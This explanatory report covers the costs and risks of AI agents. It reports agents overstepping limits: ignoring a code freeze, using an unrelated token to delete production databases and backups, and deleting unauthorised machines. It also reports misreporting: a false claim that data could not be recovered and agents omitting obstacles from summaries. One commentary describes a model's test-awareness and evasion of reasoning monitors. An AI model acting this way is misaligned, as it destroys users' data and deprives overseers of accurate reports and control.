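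Workers report far larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times across three versions of the question. The difference matters to an employer because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. METR's example is a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand but adds little to the project.

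Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and it is confident that both were exaggerating. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

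Belief in the gains already affects what people do. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, although METR considers this weak evidence. The developers who turned down paid work in the second trial are better evidence, because they gave up real money. They may have been right that AI saved them time, or they may have found the work more pleasant with it. Either way, a firm would have had trouble persuading them to stop using it long enough to find out whether it saved time.

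These results complicate the hypothesis that measured gains drive adoption. In early 2025, a perceived gain was enough to make developers want the tools, even though the measured effect was a loss. By 2026 the tools probably did produce a gain, but the developers who felt it most strongly were the hardest to include in a trial.

### Two deleted production databases

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists deleted production databases and wiped home directories among the losses that coding agents caused in 2025 and 2026. The people affected publicly described two of the best-known cases.

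In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application by describing what he wanted to Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent in writing not to change anything without his permission. The agent then ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The development and live versions of the application shared a database, so a command issued during development could destroy live data. No technical barrier enforced his instruction to the agent.

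The agent told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, its false statement would have done him more harm than the deletion did.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, offered a refund and said that such a deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and worked on a mode that would let users plan with the agent but stop it from changing anything. Lemkin lost time, and Replit bore the refund, the repair work and the bad publicity.

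In the second case, the harm spread further. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 he wrote on X that an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in his company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

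The agent had no suitable credentials for this, but it found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's system accepted it for any operation, including deletion. One request deleted the production database in about nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The most recent other copy was about three months old.

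Customers then arrived to collect vehicles, and the car-rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that deletions made in this way no longer take effect immediately. The rental firms had not chosen to use a coding agent and may not have known that PocketOS did, so the harm to them was an externality unless they demanded compensation or left PocketOS.

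OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar error. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. When the model could not find machines with those names where it looked, it chose three others without asking. It killed running processes on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped after the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. OpenAI detected the episode in a simulation of deployment that used its internal traffic.

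At both PocketOS and OpenAI, the agent took a destructive way around an obstacle instead of stopping. Better models may do this less often, but the fixes at Replit and Railway do not depend on the model. They are forms of containment, which limits what an agent may do and how much damage it can cause. A separate database, a token that works only for web addresses, or a delay before deletion also protects against careless people.

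People also delete production databases by mistake, as an engineer did in 2017 at GitLab, a company that hosts code. Comparing agents with staff would require the number of serious deletions per 1,000 hours of work for each, and nobody has published those figures. Accounts like Lemkin's and Crane's show that agents cause such losses, but not how often.

They also do not show that either man had weighed a measured gain against this risk. Lemkin was trying out a new way of making software. Crane's agent was not supposed to touch production, so he could reasonably have thought that it could break a test system at most.

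### An interruption at Amazon

A large firm with strict procedures can make a similar mistake. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours the previous December. Engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on.

Amazon published a correction saying that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. The company added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to production.

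The two accounts agree on more than the dispute suggests. Amazon is right that the permissions allowed the deletion. But an engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated before deleting an entire environment to solve a smaller problem, though nobody outside Amazon can tell whether a person would have deleted it. The remedy again limited access, and it added a human check, which will take some of the time the agent saves.

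The absence of customer inquiries suggests that the harm was small, but a customer who found a spending report unavailable might just have tried again the next day instead of complaining. The Financial Times also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Amazon could meet that target even in a week when an agent took a service down, because the target only measures use.

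### Releasing changes without human review

Firms can save time on human review by letting automated tests decide whether an agent's change goes live. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked its readers and panel members about this in July and August 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either allowed some changes on automated evaluation alone or were preparing to do so within a year. In August the figure was 56%.

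The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom worked at organisations without such agents. Of the remaining 118 or so, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were working towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

The July and August surveys sampled different people, all of whom had chosen to take part, so the samples were not random and the surveys did not follow the same organisations over time. If the samples had been random, the August figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the fall from 75% to 56% would be statistically significant even if only 30 people had answered in July.

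The mix of respondents changed in at least one way, as people with the final say on buying AI rose from 44% of the July sample to 53% of the August one. This does not explain the fall, because these decision-makers were the keener group in July, when 88% of those with agents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. That implies about 65% for everyone else, if both groups were equally likely to have agents. With the August mix of respondents, the July total would have been slightly higher, at about 77%. Among decision-makers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61% in August.

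The samples may also have differed in the kinds of company they reached, though. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in a single month, and organisations rarely adopt software that quickly. This makes the surveys weak evidence that firms changed their minds over the summer, but they are still reasonable evidence that many firms want a person to approve an agent's changes.

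Firms have some reason to be wary of automated tests. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment said that, within the previous year, at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers could see. The survey did not measure how often these failures happened or how severe they were, so the problem may be smaller than the figure suggests. A firm that releases 200 agents or features a year after they pass its tests, each with a 1 in 200 chance of causing such a failure, has a 63% chance of at least one.

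When VentureBeat asked which investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review, 26% chose tools for monitoring live systems, and 21% chose automated evaluation. The gap between the first two is too small to mean much. These answers do not suggest that firms ignore errors for the sake of speed. A firm learns of a production outage at once, through alarms and complaints, so an outage gives it a stronger reason for caution than a wrong answer about a refund does.

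### Obstacles missing from an agent's report

A developer who supervises several agents cannot watch everything they do and often relies on the summary each one writes at the end. If a summary leaves out a problem, the developer may approve work that nobody has properly checked.

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

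Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 tasks, and missing files or broken connections make 50 of them impossible to do properly. An agent that reports every obstacle finishes 950 tasks and hands 50 back. A second agent fills the gaps with guesses in 30 of those 50 without reporting the problem. The firm's records for the second agent show 980 finished tasks, fewer requests for help and probably less time per task, although it also did only 950 properly. A manager who compared the agents on these records would choose the second.

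The 30 bad results might show up weeks later as a wrong price or a report based on old data. A developer may then record them as ordinary bugs, and the cost of the omission will appear in the maintenance budget. An A/B test of the two agents could miss this cost even with a very large sample, because each agent reports whether its own task succeeded.

OpenAI had no test for the flattery of April 2025, but it measured these omissions, published the result and added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce them. It also released the models. A business that builds its own agent on them would have to write and test similar instructions itself.

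The test results may understate the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that tests will become more misleading as models improve, so a newer model that only matches an older one's score is a step backwards. This is a judgement about the trend, and the fall in improper actions counts against it.

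A firm can avoid relying on the agent's account by keeping its own log of what the agent did. If a task required a certain file and the log has no record of the agent opening it, a simple program can flag the result for review. Such a check works only for obstacles that somebody anticipated. For the rest, the firm needs people to redo or inspect a random sample of the tasks marked as finished, including those whose summaries mention no problem.

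## Automated trading and the Knight Capital failure

A firm that trades shares by computer can see within minutes whether a software change made money, while a software team may need months to find out whether a coding agent saves time. The trading firm also keeps the profit or bears the loss itself. If firms tolerate errors mainly because the harm comes late or falls on someone else, trading firms should be among the most careful users of automation. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, was not careful enough. In 2012, a mistake in installing software caused 45 minutes of unintended trading, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

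### The race for speed

Most stock exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a firm has offered to sell a share at a certain price and news makes the share worth more, the firm has to cancel its offer quickly. Other firms see the same news and try to buy at the old price before the offer is cancelled. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) call this sniping in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Whoever arrives first takes the whole profit, even with a lead of a millionth of a second. Firms therefore spend heavily on tiny speed advantages that they can use many times a day. One cable between Chicago and New York cost about $300 million and cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

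In a simplified version of their model, N equally fast firms trade one share. One firm posts offers to buy and sell, each at a distance h from the share's true value, and the rest wait to snipe. Each day, I investors trade for reasons of their own and pay h each. The value also jumps K times a day by an amount J, which is larger than h. All the firms see each jump at once, so each has a 1/N chance of acting first. Speed costs each firm c a day. Since a firm can choose either role, both roles must pay equally well, and firms keep joining until none makes a profit. These conditions give

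I × h = K × (J − h) = N × c

The three terms are what investors pay, the total prize for sniping, and total spending on speed. With 300 investors and 100 jumps of 2p a day, h is 0.5p and each term equals 150p. If speed costs each firm 15p, ten firms take part. The firm with the posted offers collects 150p from investors, loses 135p to the other nine, and spends the remaining 15p on speed. Each sniper wins 15p and spends it on speed as well, so the investors' 150p all goes to speed and no firm makes a profit.

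Faster equipment does not shrink the prize, because h does not depend on how fast the firms are. Budish and colleagues found the same pattern in real prices. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York track the same share index, and traders can profit when their prices briefly diverge. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit on it hardly changed. The researchers propose replacing continuous trading with an auction every tenth of a second, in which all matched orders trade at one price, so that being a microsecond faster would seldom matter.

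### Races on the London Stock Exchange

For years nobody knew how much sniping went on, because ordinary exchange data leave out failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange through the UK regulator. Their data cover about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel the same offers at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

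The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but the exchange processed the winner's first because of small random delays inside its computers. Trades made in races were about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of the races.

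An average race was worth about £2. With 537 races a day for each of 100 shares, that made about £107,000 a day, or £27 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues estimated about £60 million a year for the whole UK market and extrapolated to $5 billion for share trading worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

The races work like a tax on investors of about 0.53 basis points (0.0053%) on trades outside the races, or 53p on a trade of £10,000. The average cost of trading immediately, measured by the effective spread, was just over 3 basis points, so eliminating the races would reduce it by about 17%. Aquilina and colleagues consider the tax too small for ordinary households to worry about, though it matters to large investors. They also note that electronic trading has, on the whole, made trading cheaper.

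These firms measure their gain in money rather than by a proxy metric, and nothing suggests that they have misjudged it. Each investor loses too little to notice. A more accurate test would not give a trading firm a reason to stop competing on speed, because speed is profitable.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what went wrong at Knight in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

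Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function of the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled. Knight did not test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

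In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake. As a result, the flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

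At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending emails to staff that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, the eighth server sent new orders continuously, however many shares it had already bought or sold. Senior staff saw large positions building up, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

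In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

The failure also gave some other traders worse prices than they would otherwise have received, and gave others better prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%.

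Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but no automatic control enforced it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have halted trading almost at once. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that displayed positions but not their limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

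The firm also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

A likely explanation for these failures is that a loss this large had never appeared in Knight's figures. As with a coding agent that rarely destroys a database, past results looked good until the day of the disaster. Delayed or external costs cannot explain the failures, because most of the loss fell on Knight within the hour. The SEC's order also does not suggest that Knight had weighed a measured gain against the risk, or had left out checks to save microseconds. Even if Knight had put the chance of such a disaster at 1% a year, the expected loss of $4.6 million a year would have easily exceeded the cost of having a second technician check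 each installation.

### The market access rule

The SEC penalised Knight under Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or other trading venue, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. They must:

- block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
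- block orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates;
- keep a written description of their controls and review them regularly;
- have the chief executive certify every year that the controls comply.

Most of these requirements had been in force for more than a year when Knight failed. Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. But the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and did not notice the drafting error.

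Knight agreed to pay $12 million in a case the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was about 38 times larger, so the penalty added little to Knight's incentive to avoid another such loss.

The case shows that a firm can complete the paperwork without having the controls. It is harder to judge how well the rule works elsewhere, because orders that brokers block never reach the market, so outsiders see the failures but can't count the disasters prevented. The best evidence for automatic limits comes from calculations based on Knight's $2 million ceiling.

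### Trading halts after the crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 9% on the day, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. Regulators and exchanges responded by limiting price movements. These limits protect against a different danger than the market access rule does.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Who applies it |
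|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | A broker's orders and financial exposure | Brokers and dealers with market access |
| Limit up-limit down | Sudden changes in the price of one stock | Exchanges and other trading venues |
| Market-wide circuit breakers | The fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day | All US stock exchanges |

From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began to replace this with the limit up-limit down rule, which forbids trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. For most large stocks, the band extends 5% above and below that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes.

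Market-wide circuit breakers date from the aftermath of the 1987 crash, and regulators tightened them after 2010. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops all trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

In May 2010, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in an important Chicago futures contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards, which is some evidence that pauses help. But on 24 August 2015, a morning of heavy selling, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, and many of the pauses were in funds that hold baskets of shares. When a fund or some of the shares it holds cannot trade, traders find it harder to bring the fund's price back in line with the value of its holdings, so the pauses may have prolonged some of the errors they were meant to correct.

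The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March it took effect just after the opening, and the index still closed 12% lower. A halt gives people time to find buyers and check their systems, but it cannot prevent a fall that has a real cause. Nobody can observe how that day would have gone without the halt.

Only a limit on Knight's own exposure could have stopped the loss early. Price limits would not have saved the firm. In 2012, trading pauses for individual stocks did not operate during the first 15 minutes of trading. Knight also spread its orders over 154 stocks, and a firm can build up a ruinous position without moving any one price by 10% in five minutes.

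### Trading agents for individual investors

In 2026 several US brokers began letting customers hand trading over to AI agents. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), Public introduced its agents on 31 March, Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May, and Coinbase and SoFi followed in June. At the end of September Robinhood began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). A customer can ask an agent to buy $200 of a stock, or to look for opportunities all night.

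Robinhood gives each agent a separate account and lets the customer cap how much the agent can trade at a time. Customers can also require the agent to ask before each trade. These measures help contain the agent, but the customer decides how strict they are.

More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by late September, and agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. These figures measure only adoption, and many of the transactions may be requests for data instead of trades, since they average about 200 a day per account.

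It is unclear who is liable if an agent loses a customer's savings. Robinhood told Roberts that hosting an agent does not amount to giving financial advice, and compared an agent's suggestions to what a customer might hear from a friend. According to Finder, Robinhood also says that the agents customers connect themselves are third-party tools, which it does not supervise or audit. If this position holds, a bad trade costs Robinhood nothing directly, and the customer bears the loss. Robinhood would still have reason to care about customers who lose money and leave.

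This evidence concerns individual investors. Banks and hedge funds can also use language models, but a firm that found a profitable way to trade with one would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Whether the agents make money

Early trials gave conflicting results. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) reported in *When Agents Trade* that agents could trade profitably in live markets and often did better than buying and holding. One system gained 8.61% on Tesla shares. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes Alpha Arena, a public contest in which six leading models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency contracts without human help. Two made money in the first season and four lost money.

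Such contests are short and nobody can repeat them, so luck may decide the ranking. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade replays of the US stock market in 2020, 2022 and 2026, in a total of 91 runs. Two runs of the same model in the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, although only their random starting points differed. In the 2026 replay, the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart.

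Wang separated the part of each return that came from holding the market, or a style such as growth stocks, from the part that came from picking individual stocks. None of the 91 runs showed a statistically significant gain from stock picking. In the 2026 replay, no model averaged more than 8.1%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule returned 19.0%. The models were mostly small or mid-sized, so stronger ones might do better. A year of prices is also too short to detect modest skill in a single run.

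The same study shows how a careless test can produce a false gain. Wang tried a simple rule that buys a company's stock after good news and bets against it after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. But 178 headlines had come out after the market closed, too late to trade at that day's closing price. When the test used each headline only after its publication, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. A firm relying on the faulty test would deploy a losing system because of its measured gain.

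The largest record of agents trading real money comes from a company that ran them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit. Every purchase or sale cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent had to gain almost 5% on a trade to break even. These conditions were much harsher than the stock market's.

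A second group of agents, mostly trading with simulated money at live prices, also did badly. Over one week in August, 15% of them made a profit, compared with 53% of a sample of people trading on the same exchange. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard and may not represent its typical users. The agents typically borrowed enough to multiply their gains and losses by five, whether markets were calm or turbulent.

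Barton and colleagues tried to make the agents more careful by having them state how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close their position, but the agents that did so traded the same amounts as before. An automatic rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, mostly by preventing the worst losses. Wang found that written instructions can work, as one rule about holding cash reduced an agent's share of money in stocks by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons. Neither remedy improved the agents' choice of investments, and even Barton and colleagues' best automatic rule would not have made trading profitable.

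### Similar models acting alike

If many investors use the same few models, their mistakes may not cancel out. Suppose that n agents each trade an amount that varies with standard deviation σ, and that the correlation between any two agents' trades is ρ. The standard deviation of their combined trades is

σ√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

For 10,000 independent agents, the standard deviation of their combined trades is 100σ. If the correlation between agents is 0.1, it is about 3,160σ, or 32 times as much. Even slight similarity can make many small accounts act like one large trader.

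Barton and colleagues recorded 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts buying the same cryptocurrency within an hour on 1 March 2026. All of them ran the same model, and they had only 12 currencies to choose from. People also rush into fashionable cryptocurrencies, and customers had given the agents instructions, so the model may not have been the main cause. The team's earlier paper on these accounts, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), describes its evidence of herding as observational.

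Wang's replay of the 2020 crash supports the same conclusion for models from different companies. The agents held an average of 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after much of the recovery. If agents managed a large share of real investments, such selling would deepen a crash. However, all the models received the same summary of market conditions, and frightened people also sell in a crash.

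Agents could also cause trouble by reasoning about other traders. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy whatever is rising.

In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about these risks. They asked whether the SEC had studied herding by similar models, whether it required limits on order sizes, and whether a broker keeps all its usual duties when a customer trades through someone else's agent. They also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in software that guides investors.

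Other regulators have mostly applied existing duties to the new tools. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reminded firms in November 2026 that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, wants them to tighten their controls on AI in 2027. FINRA, the international Financial Stability Board and a Canadian regulator had already called AI a threat to financial stability. Their reasons were high share prices, growing borrowing by individual investors and weak cybersecurity, according to Randall (2026) in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*.

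### Limits at a central point

Knight's software followed fixed rules, so a test of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. A firm that tests a language model once learns less about what the model will do next time. Barton and colleagues gave three models the same trading situations several times and required them to choose a trade. One model changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and the other two did so in about 90% to 95%. The changes did not measurably affect the quality of the choices, but they make an agent's behavior harder to predict.

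Order limits work without such predictions. An agent's order has to pass through a broker before it reaches an exchange, and either can reject it without knowing whether faulty code, a language model or a tired person produced it. However, a limit that would stop an agent from trying to spend $10 million from an account holding $1,000 would not stop it from slowly losing the $1,000 through trades of ordinary size.

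Most businesses that use agents have no equivalent of an exchange, though a few intermediaries can play a similar role. A bank can cap the payments an agent makes, and a hosting company can delay deletions, as Railway now does. But a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund goes straight to the customer, and the answer has no price or size that a computer could check against a limit.

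## Liability and insurance as limits on autonomous agents

Even when nobody can prevent an agent's mistake, the law can make someone pay for it, which gives that person a reason to check the agent's work. Insurance spreads the cost, and an insurer that inspects its customers can encourage the same checks.

### How much checking a firm will pay for

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI is making work cheap to produce much faster than it is making work cheap to check. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. In their model, the cost of checking a task is

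c = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. A reader can judge a picture in seconds, but a corporate strategy may take years to fail. The firm sets a verification budget B, the most it will pay to check any one task, and leaves tasks that cost more unchecked.

The firm chooses B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L

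- C(B) is what the firm spends on verification in total.
- L is the amount of work its agents do.
- s(B) is the share of that work it verifies, which rises with B.
- τ measures how well the agents follow people's intentions, from 0 to 1.
- ℓ is the weight of the resulting harm in the firm's own accounts, through lawsuits, fines, insurance premiums or lost customers. Catalini and colleagues allow any value from zero upwards, but it is easiest to read ℓ as the share of the harm that the firm pays for.

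Raising the budget slightly adds C′(B) to the firm's spending. It also raises the verified share by s′(B), which prevents (1 − τ)L × s′(B) of harm and saves the firm ℓ times that amount. The best budget is the one at which the extra cost equals the extra saving:

C′(B) = ℓ(1 − τ)L × s′(B)

For example, suppose C(B) = B, so B is total spending, and s(B) = 1 − e^(−B), so each further unit of spending verifies less additional work. Let (1 − τ)L, the harm if the firm checks nothing, be 10. The condition becomes 1 = 10ℓe^(−B), so the unverified share, e^(−B), equals 1/(10ℓ).

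| Share of harm the firm pays for (ℓ) | Spending on verification | Work left unverified | Total harm | Harm the firm pays for | Harm others bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 50% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The firm pays 1 for harm in every row, so a regulator who looked only at compensation payments could not tell a firm that checks nine-tenths of its work from one that checks none.

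Better agents do not necessarily reduce harm. Suppose that ℓ is 0.2 and the agents improve until unchecked work would cause 5 units of harm instead of 10. The firm then stops checking, and the total harm stays at 5. Less checking exactly offsets the improvement only because of the formula chosen for s(B), but the general model has the same tendency, since a firm with a higher τ spends less on verification.

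When firms check their AI agents' work, they produce tools, precedents and safety knowledge that everyone can use. Catalini and colleagues conclude that each firm will check too little if it pays for only part of the harm its agents cause, and they recommend strict liability or compulsory insurance to increase the share it pays.

### Measuring ℓ and τ

To calculate ℓ, a firm must know the total harm, including harm that nobody complains about. It could have experts examine a random sample of its agents' work, ask the affected customers what each error cost them, and compare the total with what the firm lost in refunds and business. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate ℓ for any real firm. If only one in 1,000 misled customers brought a claim like the one in Moffatt v. Air Canada, ℓ would be about 0.001 before counting any damage to the airline's reputation, whereas the firm in the example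 starts checking only when ℓ exceeds 0.1.

A single value of ℓ also obscures large differences between errors. The same firm may pay for nearly all the harm from a wrong invoice but almost none of the harm from bad advice to a member of the public.

Measuring τ is harder still. An agent may follow instructions well when it writes code but badly when a customer argues with it, and it may behave differently in a test than in actual use. The model also multiplies 1 − τ by the amount of work, which assumes that every unit of misdirected work does equal damage. A firm could replace τ with an average loss per unchecked task, which it can estimate from a sample, though the sample would probably miss rare disasters.

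The model also assumes that verified work does no harm, which makes verification look more effective than it is. If checkers catch only 80% of the harm in the work they check, the firm that verifies 90% of its work leaves 2.8 units of harm instead of 1. Using a second AI system as the checker may cut costs, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may miss the same errors as the first, so the verified share would rise without a matching fall in harm.

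Second, the example treats the supply of experts, S, as fixed. Catalini and colleagues expect it to shrink as AI takes over the junior work through which people gain experience, and they suggest training people on simulated cases to make up for the lost experience. Halving S doubles the cost of checking every task, so a budget that was once enough would cover less work.

The calculation also assumes a fixed amount of agent work, though a firm facing a higher ℓ might use fewer agents instead of checking more. Catalini and colleagues include this choice in their wider model but leave fully formalizing it to a later version of the paper. Legislators can use the model to understand why ℓ matters, but not yet to decide how high to set it.

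### Who pays under contracts and current law

AI suppliers often use contracts to keep ℓ, their share of a loss, low. In their study of when agent automation becomes profitable, Xu and colleagues note that providers often disclaim consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as sales lost during an outage. Software contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If a company pays $60,000 a year for an agent that causes a $2 million loss, such a cap limits the supplier's share to 3%.

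This division can be sensible, because the customer decides what the agent is allowed to access. In the database deletions described earlier, the permissions mattered as much as the model. But a customer cannot inspect or retrain the supplier's model, so a low liability cap also protects the supplier from the cost of faults that only the supplier could fix.

Some suppliers accept particular risks. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over its AI products. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini expects such promises to become a product in their own right, which he calls "liability as a service". A supplier that sold an agent with a promise to pay for the agent's errors would raise its own ℓ. It would need enough capital to keep the promise, so Catalini and colleagues think a few large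 firms might dominate the business.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost. The law still allows other defences, such as that the defendant did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

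AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation, so an injured party still needs an existing ground for a claim, such as negligence or breach of contract. It also does not cancel a liability cap in a contract between two businesses. If a business has no contract with the party it is suing, California courts generally do not award it damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence unless the two had a special relationship.

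Trout and colleagues explain that US courts often judge negligence by the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. But a rule that requires the right amount of care has little effect on a firm if customers rarely sue.

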